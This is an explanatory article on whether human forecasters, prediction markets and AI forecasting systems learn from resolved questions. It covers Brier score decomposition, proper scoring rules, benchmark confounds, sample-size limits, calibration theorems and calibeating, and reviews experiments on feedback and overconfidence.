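# Do forecasters, prediction markets and AI models learn from resolved questions?

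## What would count as learning from feedback?

Probabilistic forecasting means stating the probability of a future event as a number. Meteorologists, economists, intelligence analysts and gamblers have long done this, and large language models now do it too. Forecasters build up a record that anyone can check against what happened. One might expect them to use that record to correct their mistakes, especially the common one of overconfidence. Testing whether they do takes some care, because scores can improve for reasons unrelated to learning.

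### A forecasting round

A round starts when somebody writes a question with a deadline and rules for settling it. The forecaster gives a probability. After the deadline, the question *resolves* (its outcome becomes known), the forecaster receives a score, and the next round begins.

Feedback on a forecast can arrive the next day or take years. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, gives language models 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, half come from templates applied to data series such as stock prices and conflict counts, and half from prediction platforms, where a question like "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" can stay open for years. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads 125 news websites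 each day, writes questions that resolve the following day, and feeds the outcomes back into the forecasting model.

### Measuring the error

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events they put at 70% happen. A forecaster is *overconfident* if their probabilities are too extreme for their accuracy. For example, events they put at 90% might happen only 75% of the time, or events they put at 10% might happen 25% of the time. If the forecast is a range, such as inflation between 2% and 3%, overconfidence means the range is too narrow.

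The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, take the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and average over the questions. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some papers add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

If a forecaster says 90% on each of 100 questions and 75 come true, each hit adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each miss adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average, or Brier score, is (75 × 0.01 + 25 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.21. Saying 75% every time would have scored 0.1875. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 0.15 gap between the stated 90% and the observed 75%. Learning to correct this overconfidence could remove the 0.0225 but not the remaining 0.1875.

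The forecaster needs *discrimination* to get below 0.1875. This is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. (Many papers call it "resolution", which is easy to confuse with the resolution of a question.) Suppose the forecaster can sort the same 100 questions into 60 likely ones, of which 57 resolve yes, and 40 less likely ones, of which 18 do. Forecasting 95% for each question in the first group and 45% for each in the second lowers the score to 0.1275.

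Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits exactly into these parts, and Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, give the general form. Group the forecasts by stated probability. For each group, let *w* be its share of the questions, *f* the stated probability and *o* the frequency with which its events happened, and let *b* be the frequency over all questions. Then

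Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

where uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), miscalibration is the sum of *w*(*f* − *o*)² over the groups, and discrimination is the sum of *w*(*o* − *b*)². Uncertainty depends only on the questions. The other two terms depend on the forecaster.

| Forecasts on the same 100 questions | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | ECE |
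|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 0.1875 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.15 |
| 75% on all | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 95% on 60, 45% on 40 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.0600 | 0.1275 | 0 |
| 100% on 60, 35% on 40 | 0.1875 | 0.0055 | 0.0600 | 0.1330 | 0.07 |

The last row shows why the split is useful. That forecaster is overconfident, with probabilities too extreme in both groups, but still scores far better than the perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 75% for every question. A forecaster who moved from the second row to the fourth would lower their Brier score by almost a third while becoming more overconfident.

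The final column is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which machine-learning papers often report in place of Murphy's term. It is the average absolute difference between *f* and *o*, weighted by *w*. ECE has no sign, so a forecaster who says 60% when 75% of the events happen also gets 0.15 for the opposite mistake. Grouping is a weak point of both measures, because real forecasts rarely repeat the same number and the analyst has to round them into bins. Merkle and Hartman caution that Murphy's terms are biased when estimated from a sample.

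A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which outcomes are more likely. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasting whether each of 100 cardinals in a conclave will become pope. Giving every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. These forecasts are less well calibrated, because one in five of the cardinals given 10% becomes pope, but they are more useful and have a better Brier score (about 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better). In a tournament in late 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus found that its professional forecasters and the best AI bot were both well calibrated, but the professionals were more accurate because they discriminated better between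 events that would happen and events that wouldn't.

### Scores that reward the honest number

Feedback can only teach good habits if the score rewards them. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard definition: a scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. If the forecaster believes the chance is *p* and reports *f*, the expected score is

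*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

and the right-hand side is smallest when *f* = *p*.

Absolute error, which leaves out the square, doesn't reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *f*, the expected absolute error is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. This is a straight line in *f*, so the best report is always 0% or 100%. Someone who believes 75% expects an error of 0.375 from reporting 75% and 0.25 from reporting 100%. A forecaster who learned from that score would learn to be overconfident. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, has a related fault because it counts 51% and 99% the same.

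It is easy to think a score is strictly proper when it isn't. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. They first wrote that it was strictly proper because it preserves the ranking, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the index is 1 minus the absolute error, which gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. That incentive shrinks as questions accumulate, and with ten independent questions the report with the best expected score is already very close to the honest one.

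### Two kinds of feedback, two kinds of error

*Outcome feedback* is only a report of what happened. *Performance feedback* is a summary of the forecaster's record, such as a score or a table comparing stated probabilities with how often the events happened.

From outcome feedback, the forecaster who says 90% sees about three hits for every miss. No single miss contradicts a 90% forecast, so to discover that they are overconfident, the forecaster must remember what they said about each question, pool the questions and count. A calibration table does the counting for them and shows that when they said 90%, the event happened 75% of the time. A Brier score of 0.21 is also performance feedback, but on its own it doesn't show whether the forecaster should lower their confidence or look for better information.

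Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, trace miscalibration to both systematic biases and random errors. A systematic bias shifts forecasts the same way every time, as when someone reports 90% whenever they believe 75%. Random error varies from forecast to forecast, but it can look just like overconfidence. Suppose every event in a set has a 70% chance, and a forecaster, for no good reason, gives half of them 90% and the other half 50%. The average forecast is exactly right, but only 70% of the events given 90% happen, so the forecaster looks overconfident in a calibration table. Lowering all their probabilities would make the average wrong. The forecaster needs to be more consistent, and averaging several attempts at the same question might help.

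A systematic bias has the convenient property that somebody else can remove it. *Recalibration* means correcting stated probabilities with a formula fitted to past outcomes. One that Han and Budescu discuss raises the odds to a power γ:

corrected *p* = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)

With γ = 0.5, a forecast of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1), which is the correction the forecaster in the example needs. Users get better forecasts, but the forecaster has learned nothing and will keep saying 90%.

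### What can pass for learning

Recalibration is a harmless case, since whoever applies it knows about it. Other changes between rounds are easier to miss.

A forecaster's Brier score can improve just because the questions got easier. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who knows only the base rate *b* scores *b*(1 − *b*) on average, which is 0.25 on coin-flip questions and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. If half of next year's coin-flip questions are replaced by such rare events, the average score drops from 0.25 to about 0.15 with no gain in skill. ForecastBench tries to correct for this. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from its Brier score, then adds back the average difficulty. For questions from prediction markets, the difficulty is the market price's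 own Brier score. The correction makes overall accuracy more comparable between rounds, but it doesn't separate calibration from discrimination.

The mix can also shift within a round, because short-term questions resolve first. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), gives an example in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. As more questions resolved, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters by April.

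**More information** can improve scores. A forecast made the day before an election should beat one made in the spring, so scores improve if forecasters answer later in each round or the questions have shorter horizons. Other people's forecasts are information too. Bastani and colleagues found that when GPT-4.5's prompt included market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The extreme case is *leakage*, where information about the outcome reaches a forecaster who is not supposed to have it. Paleka and colleagues show how this happens when researchers test models on past events. A web search restricted to earlier dates can return a page that its publisher has since updated and that may contain the answer.

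A group's average score can improve because weaker forecasters drop out, even if nobody gets better at forecasting. For example, if five forecasters score 0.15 and five score 0.25, and three of the weaker ones quit, the average improves from 0.20 to 0.18.

**Better tools and new models.** A forecaster may get a better news source, or a developer may replace the model inside a forecasting system without renaming the system. Cassi AI's system led the AI entries on ForecastBench's main leaderboard in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* notes that since January the company had refined how the system gathers and organizes information. The scores after those changes come from a somewhat different system.

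*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calculates that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, their Brier scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation.

Several of these can operate at once, as they did in Metaculus's tournaments for AI bots. Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professionals using a head-to-head score, in which zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The improvement after 2025 need not mean that the bots learned from feedback, because Metaculus picks a new team from the leaderboard each season and the underlying models changed completely.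 In a survey reported in Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, all of the ten best-placed bot makers who responded had used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, none of which existed in 2024.

Metaculus kept a rough control, a simple bot running GPT-4o. It finished 4th among the bots in its first season, then 17th, then 44th out of 45, which suggests that the other bots were improving. But the control changed too. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, on the first quarter of 2025, lists small changes to GPT-4o, changes to the prompt, a different news provider, and the addition of numeric and multiple-choice questions. The professional forecasters had also gained more practice as a team and better AI tools. Metaculus concluded that it could not be sure how the bots had changed over time.

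Some learning from resolved questions probably did take place in these tournaments, but by the bots' developers rather than the bots themselves. In its survey for the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that good bot makers read their bot's reasoning on past questions and rewrote its instructions for the next ones.

### The test

A forecaster has learned from feedback if the same forecaster makes a smaller systematic error on new, comparable questions because of earlier outcomes.

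"The same forecaster" has a simple meaning for a person. For an AI system, it means that the lesson is stored in something the system keeps, such as its notes or weights, and that the underlying model isn't replaced. A market's traders come and go, so it makes most sense to treat the price as the forecast and ask whether its errors shrink, even if they shrink partly because traders who were wrong lost their money and left.

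The Brier score alone is not enough to show a smaller systematic error, because it can improve through better discrimination while overconfidence stays the same or grows. Testing on new questions keeps memorized answers from counting as learning.

The "because of earlier outcomes" part is the hardest to establish. People improve with practice even when nobody tells them how they did, so comparing their forecasts before and after feedback is not enough. An experimenter can give two similar groups the same questions, tell only one group the outcomes, and then compare the groups on new questions. This is easier with a language model than with people, because a developer can keep a frozen copy of the model and test it and the updated model on the same new questions.

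## How much can a resolved question teach?

A forecaster learns very little from a single resolved question. Suppose a forecaster puts 90% on an event and wonders whether the events they put at 90% happen 90% of the time or only 80%. They start out thinking the two rates equally likely. If the event happens, the odds in favor of the 90% rate rise by a factor of 0.9/0.8, so the forecaster should be 53% sure of it. If the event doesn't happen, the odds halve (0.1/0.2), and they should be 33% sure. The forecaster learns more from a miss than from a hit, but misses are rare, and even after one there is still a one-in-three chance that the 90% rate is right.

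### How many questions it takes

The forecaster has to collect many such questions and count. If the true rate is 80%, the share of events that happen among *n* independent questions will vary around 80% with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), or 0.4/√*n*. A common rule is to take a gap seriously once it reaches two standard errors, because chance alone produces a gap that large only about one time in twenty. The gap between 90% and 80% is 0.1, so the forecaster needs

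2 × 0.4/√*n* = 0.1

which gives √*n* = 8 and *n* = 64. With 64 forecasts of 90%, they expect about 58 hits and get about 51.

Even with 64 questions, the error will go undetected about half the time, because the observed share will be above 80% by chance, leaving a gap of less than two standard errors. Detecting the error about 85% of the time takes roughly 144 questions.

For a true rate *p* and a gap *d*, the same rule gives *n* = 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² questions, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

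| Stated probability | True rate | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 34 |
| 90% | 80% | 64 |
| 60% | 50% | 100 |
| 90% | 85% | 204 |
| 99% | 98% | 784 |

The forecaster gave the same probability on all of these questions. Someone who says 90% on one question in ten therefore has to answer 640 questions to get 64 at that probability. They need fewer if they assume that their overconfidence follows one formula at every probability, such as the power correction in the previous section, but the correction will be inaccurate if that assumption is wrong.

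Comparing two forecasters' scores is hard for the same reason. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a simulation in which a perfect forecaster, who always reports the true probability, competes against noisier ones. A forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of tournaments with 50 questions.

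### Related questions and late outcomes

The calculation assumes independent questions, and real questions often share a cause. The usual correction goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965, as *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) notes. If the outcomes of any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then *n* questions are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

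independent ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that this number can never exceed 1/ρ. Both papers are about pooling answers from language models, but the arithmetic also works for forecasting questions. With a correlation of just 0.01 between every pair, the forecaster needs 176 questions to get the value of 64. With a correlation of 0.02, the ceiling is 50, so no number of questions is enough.

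The correlation is usually strong within groups of questions and weak between them. If questions come in groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group, each group is worth about 2.6 independent questions. The forecaster then needs 25 groups, or 200 questions. A benchmark can therefore be worth far fewer independent questions than it contains. Paleka and colleagues tabulate 6,402 ForecastBench questions, and 3,220 of them come from a single database of armed conflicts, where one war can affect many answers.

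Forecasters can also learn the wrong lesson when questions share a cause. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election. Suppose each party has a 50% chance of winning, and each question has an 80% chance of resolving yes if one party wins and 20% if the other does. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler assumes that the first party will win and says 80% on every question. The gambler scores about 0.16 if that party wins and 0.52 if it loses, which is worse on average (0.34). But half the time the gambler gets the better score, with a calibration table that looks perfect. When that happens, about 80% of the events that the honest forecaster put at 50% have happened, and they may conclude that they should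 make bolder forecasts.

Delay makes this worse. A forecaster who makes four 90% forecasts a month needs 16 months to make 64. If each question takes a year to resolve, the last outcome arrives after 28 months. By then the oldest forecasts are more than two years old. A human forecaster may no longer work the same way, and an AI developer has probably replaced the model.

The recorded outcome can also be wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search tool decides how questions resolved. If 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster whose 99% forecasts are right 99% of the time will appear to be right only 97% of the time. The forecaster will look overconfident, and a model trained on those outcomes will receive a noisy reward.

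### Evidence, reasoning or luck?

Suppose the forecaster has enough questions and knows that 20 of their 100 forecasts of 90% failed, instead of the expected ten. They know that something is wrong, but not what. They can't tell which failures came from their own mistakes, because about ten would have happened to a perfectly calibrated forecaster too.

In one of the failures, the forecaster gave 90% to a central bank leaving interest rates unchanged, and the bank raised them. If the forecaster missed an inflation report, they should search more thoroughly next time. If they read the report but trusted the bank's earlier statements too much, they should reason differently. If 90% was the right forecast and this was the one time in ten, they should change nothing. The forecaster can't tell from the outcome alone which explanation is right. A success is just as ambiguous, since a badly reasoned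 forecast of 90% will usually come true if the event was likely anyway.

Knowing the outcome also distorts how people look back on a question. After the bank has raised rates, the signs seem obvious, and people tend to remember having thought the rise more likely than they did. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. A written forecast protects forecasters against misremembering the probability they gave, but they can still decide afterward that the inflation report was the decisive clue, even though the bank did nothing after similar reports on other occasions.

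The forecaster can separate these explanations only by comparing groups of questions, such as those where they read the latest data and those where they didn't. Each comparison splits the record into smaller groups. The forecaster would need roughly 64 forecasts at 90% on each subject to learn that they are overconfident about elections but not about interest rates.

Studying tournament winners doesn't solve this problem, because they may have won by luck. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts, so they got nearly the same score, while a few of the many less accurate ones happened to err toward the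 actual outcomes. Aldous cautions that his model treats contestants' errors as independent, which is unrealistic when they all read the same news.

### Calibration without knowledge

The evidence so far suggests that forecasters learn little from outcomes, but a theorem in *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) seems to suggest the opposite. It proves that a forecaster who sees past outcomes can become calibrated on any sequence of events without knowing anything about the subject. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that it "cannot be true", and it took seven years to be published.

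The setting is a game in which, each day, the forecaster announces a probability of rain and an opponent decides whether it rains. The opponent knows the forecaster's method and everything that has happened so far. The forecaster wins if their forecasts are calibrated in the long run.

If the forecaster's method has no randomness, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) notes that the calibration error is then always at least 50 percentage points. The forecaster can avoid this by choosing forecasts partly at random, provided that the opponent has to choose the weather before seeing the forecast.

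Hart's proof that this is enough has two steps.

1. Imagine that the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, including any dice the opponent rolls. Calibration would be easy. The forecaster would work out today's chance of rain, round it to the nearest value on a grid, and announce it.
2. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to games in which two players each have finitely many strategies and may randomize. If the forecaster has a good reply to each strategy of the opponent, then the forecaster also has a single randomized strategy that does equally well against all of them.

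The second step is surprising because it removes the need to know the opponent's strategy. Hart also calculates that *N*³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/*N*, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 10 percentage points and 8,000 days for 5.

This proof shows that a strategy exists but doesn't provide one. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple one. For each probability on the grid, the forecaster tracks how many more times it has rained on days with that forecast than the forecast implied. If the excess is exactly zero for some probability, they announce that probability. Otherwise, they find two neighboring probabilities where it has rained too often at the lower one and too rarely at the higher one, and choose between them at random, favoring the one with the smaller error.

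For example, suppose the forecaster said 60% on 20 days and it rained on 15 of them, three more than the forecast implied. On another 20 days they said 70%, and it rained on 13, one fewer than implied. The rule is to announce 60% today with probability 1/4 and 70% with probability 3/4. If the penalty is the sum of the squared errors, these two forecasts have contributed 3² + 1² = 10 so far. The table shows how today's weather would change that.

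| Today's forecast | Change in penalty if it rains | Change if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for certain | +2.56 | −3.24 |
| 70% for certain | −0.51 | +1.89 |
| 60% or 70% at random (average) | +0.26 | +0.61 |

An opponent who knew the forecast in advance could add 2.56 by making it rain on a 60% forecast, or 1.89 by keeping it dry on a 70% forecast. Against the random choice between the two, the opponent can add at most 0.61 on average. Such small increases build up too slowly to spoil calibration, and with a fine enough grid the average error eventually falls below any target. The randomness can be tiny. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) uses a similar method that also chooses between two neighboring forecasts, so the randomization "only hides the last digit of the forecast".

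The 64-question calculation is still correct, because it is about estimating the true rate behind the outcomes, which takes many independent questions. Foster and Vohra's forecaster doesn't estimate that rate. They only keep their announced numbers in line with the frequencies in their own record, which include runs of luck. This is why the theorem holds even for closely related events. Foster and Hart suggest that "backcasting" would be a better word than forecasting. The method needs a long record, and each outcome has to arrive before the next forecast, which rarely happens with questions that take months to resolve.

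The theorem also shows that calibration is a weak test. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, observe that it can't distinguish a forecaster who knows no meteorology from one who knows the true chance of rain every day. They also describe a more general result by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is very likely to pass it, then someone who knows the test but nothing about the subject can pass it just as reliably by randomizing their forecasts.

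However, the strategy for passing may be impossible to compute in practice. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which is hard enough that many encryption systems depend on it. Given enough questions, proper scores such as the Brier score can still show which of two forecasters is better, but showing that a forecaster's probabilities are the true ones also requires knowing how predictable the events are.

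### Calibeating

A meteorologist who adopted Foster and Vohra's method would become calibrated without using anything they know about the weather. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows that a forecaster can gain calibration and keep their expertise, with a simpler method than the one for calibration alone. Whenever the forecaster's own forecast is 70%, they instead announce how often it rained on the previous days when their own forecast was 70%. If it rained on 40% of those days, they announce 40%.

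This removes miscalibration but leaves discrimination unchanged, because the days stay in the same groups and only the forecast for each group changes. In the long run, the new forecasts *beat* the original forecaster's Brier score by at least its miscalibration term, or *calibration* error, hence the name.

The last forecaster in the previous section's table said 100% on 60 questions, of which 57 resolved yes, and 35% on 40 questions, of which 18 did. Calibeating gradually turns the 100% into 95% and the 35% into 45%. If the same pattern continues, the Brier score falls from 0.1330 toward 0.1275, with no loss of discrimination. Calibeating corrects underconfidence equally well. Foster and Hart imagine a forecaster who says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one, in a place where the two alternate. The corrected forecasts soon approach 100% and 0%, which is perfect. Someone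 who said 50% every day would already be calibrated, so calibeating could not improve their forecasts.

Calibeating makes no assumptions about the events, and its guarantee holds even if an opponent picks both the outcomes and the original forecasts. But the guarantee is weak until many questions have resolved. With *k* distinct forecast values and *t* resolved questions, the corrected Brier score may exceed its target by up to *k*(ln *t* + 1)/*t*. For the forecaster in the example, who uses two values, that limit is 0.11 after 100 questions, far more than the possible gain of 0.0055. After 10,000 questions it is 0.002. This is the worst case, and the excess is smaller for ordinary events, but *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proved that no method can guarantee a limit that shrinks at a faster rate. Calibeating doesn't help a forecaster who never gives the same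 number twice until somebody rounds their forecasts into groups.

The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated, but Foster and Hart show that a version with some randomization can also be calibrated. They extend the method to several forecasters at once by looking up what happened each time the group gave the same combination of forecasts. Organizers of forecasting tournaments do something related when they recalibrate a crowd's forecasts.

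### What good and bad calibration show

Good calibration is weak evidence of understanding, because a forecaster can achieve it just by tracking past forecasts and outcomes. A computer program with no other information about the subject can do the same. Foster and Hart say the procedure for yes-or-no questions is so simple that it should not be surprising to find good calibration often, for example among superforecasters. They don't claim that superforecasters consciously follow the procedure.

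Bad calibration is more revealing. Foster and Hart compare two mistakes a statistician might make. One is missing a subtle relationship between two variables, which is forgivable, and finding it later counts as a discovery. The other is making predictions that would have been better if they had all been multiplied by three, which will lead people to ask, "Didn't you look at your forecast at all?" Overconfidence is the second kind of mistake because forecasters can correct it using only their own record.

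Miscalibration is excusable if a forecaster's record is short, the outcomes arrive late, or the questions have recently changed. Someone with 30 resolved forecasts can't be expected to know that their 90% should be 80%. But if a forecaster has hundreds of promptly resolved forecasts on varied questions, and events they put at 90% still happen only 75% of the time, they are not using the record to correct their probabilities. They could do so without losing their expertise, since calibeating leaves their discrimination intact.

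## Do people correct their errors when experimenters show them the outcomes?

People often become less overconfident after seeing a good summary of their record. The improvement usually happens all at once, and much of it seems to come from people lowering their confidence on every question. Showing them only the outcomes works less reliably.

Most of the evidence comes from quizzes rather than forecasts. Participants choose between two answers, such as which of two cities has more people, and state the probability that they are right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Their overconfidence is their average stated probability minus the share of answers they got right. Experimenters don't have to wait for events to happen, so they can give feedback on hundreds of questions in a few hours. People who can't learn from such quick and plentiful feedback are unlikely to do better with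 forecasts that take months to resolve.

### One lesson from 200 answers

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer 200 questions in each of 11 sessions. Stone and Opel (2000) report in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* that after each session, each participant received a calibration graph and several scores and spent five to ten minutes discussing them with an experimenter. Participants never found out the correct answer to any question, so whatever they learned came from this summary of their performance.

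Participants' calibration improved considerably, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The two experiments trained just 24 people, and about a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

One round may have been enough because it covered 200 answers. If someone gets 70% of 200 questions right, luck could explain a gap of up to about 6.5 percentage points between their average confidence and their accuracy, under the two-standard-error rule from the previous section. Anyone more overconfident than that could see it in their first summary.

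### Comparing kinds of feedback

Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, used real forecasts. In each of four weekly sessions, participants picked the winners of 55 college football games and gave a probability for each pick. Before each of the last three sessions, they received one of four kinds of feedback:

- Outcome feedback listed their predictions from the previous week beside the final scores.
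- Calibration feedback compared their stated probabilities with how often they were right.
- Discrimination feedback gave them a score for discrimination.
- Covariance feedback split the Brier score in a different way. Its parts include the average bias, the scatter of the forecasts, and the difference between the average forecast for events that happened and for events that didn't.

Only calibration feedback clearly helped. It improved forecasters' calibration and reduced their tendency to give probabilities that were too high. Both changes happened entirely between the second and third sessions. Outcome feedback had very little effect, and the other two kinds of feedback had little more. The delay until the third session may reflect the smaller number of forecasts. With 55 forecasts, 70% of them right, luck can produce a gap of about 12 points between the probabilities given and the percentage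 right. Combining two weeks of forecasts reduces that to about 9 points.

Niu and Harvey (2022) point out in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* that the experiment had no group without feedback. People who saw only outcomes became less overconfident on average, even though their Brier scores and calibration got worse. Practice alone might have caused those changes. The missing group doesn't affect the comparison between calibration feedback and the other kinds, since all four groups had the same practice.

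Stone and Opel did include a group without feedback. They asked 84 students who knew little about art history to judge which of two periods each of 100 artworks came from. One group then saw their own calibration graphs and got a few minutes of individual advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. Another group heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and the rest did an unrelated task. Then everyone judged 100 new artworks. The table shows the results for the harder half of the artworks in both rounds.

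| Group | Overconfidence (points) | Discrimination | Correct answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration graph and advice | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't improve discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination, but the overconfidence of students who heard it rose from 4 points to 11 on the easier artworks. They had learned something about art but couldn't tell how much, and they overestimated it. They still ended with the best Brier score on the hard artworks. The students who received calibration feedback scored 0.259 on these, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

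It is also unclear how much these students learned from their own record. The experimenter read the graph for them and told them how to respond, and they kept their notes during the second test. They mostly followed the advice, rarely answering 0% or 100% and giving most answers between 30% and 70%.

### Seeing only the outcomes

Du, Shelton and Whittington (2012) found in *Does Supplementing Outcome Feedback with Performance Feedback Improve Probability Judgments?* that showing auditors only the outcomes reduced their overconfidence. Adding performance feedback brought no further benefit and sometimes made their judgments worse.

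Niu and Harvey gave 102 people (87 after excluding outliers) ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries. Participants forecast each country's inflation for the next year, 2019, and stated the probability that their forecast was within 20% of the true figure. Half of them saw the true figure after each of the first ten countries. Nobody received feedback on the last ten, so the researchers could test whether feedback taught people something or only made them try harder while they were receiving it.

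On average, people forecast inflation 0.38 percentage points too high without feedback and 0.22 points too high with it, and most of this improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. However, the average size of the errors was 0.88 points in both groups, because forecasts in the feedback group were more scattered. Niu and Harvey suggest that seeing the true figures made inflation look more volatile, so people imitated that volatility in their forecasts. Averaging several people's forecasts would remove much of this scatter but not a shared bias, so the feedback could still help someone who combines forecasts.

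Overconfidence stayed at 24 points in the feedback group and rose from 29 to 38 points in the other group. Practice didn't make people more accurate, and feedback seems to have stopped it from making them more confident.

In a second experiment with 451 people (388 in the analysis), Niu and Harvey gave feedback ten times, five times, twice or not at all. Feedback again reduced how much people overestimated inflation, and it lowered overconfidence by 4 or 5 points. People who received it twice did as well as those who received it ten times. Even so, participants with feedback had an average Brier score of about 0.30 for their confidence judgments, again worse than they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

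These participants may not have learned a general lesson. All 20 forecasts were for 2019, when inflation fell in 14 of the 20 countries. After seeing a few outcomes, people could have concluded that inflation was low that year, which would have helped with the remaining countries but not with forecasts for 2022. Niu and Harvey reply that if participants had gradually discovered this, they would have lowered their forecasts over the first ten countries, and they didn't. But participants could have discovered it after one or two countries, which is about how quickly the benefits of feedback appeared.

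Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran larger experiments, with 610 and 871 people, and found that neither of two kinds of feedback improved calibration. Participants chose the more populous of two cities and stated their confidence. A control group got no feedback. A second group learned whether each answer was right and saw their percentage of correct answers after each block of questions. A third group also got a score for each answer and, after each block, a report of how over- or underconfident they had been.

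The score was a variant of the logarithmic scoring rule, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, designed it to be intuitive for people whose answers are either right or wrong. Participants who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking were better calibrated overall, but they didn't improve more from block to block.

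### Why the results conflict

**Difficulty** explains some of the disagreement. Stone and Opel argue that outcomes reduce overconfidence when people learn from them that they are doing worse than they thought. In a 1987 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, participants first answered five questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then saw the correct answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others were overconfident. In a 1997 experiment with a vocabulary test, outcome feedback made people more overconfident, presumably because they felt they were doing well. But in a 1996 experiment by Vladimir Subbotin, which asked people to compare European cities or countries, outcomes corrected underconfidence on easy questions and did not reduce overconfidence on hard ones, which is the reverse of what this explanation predicts.

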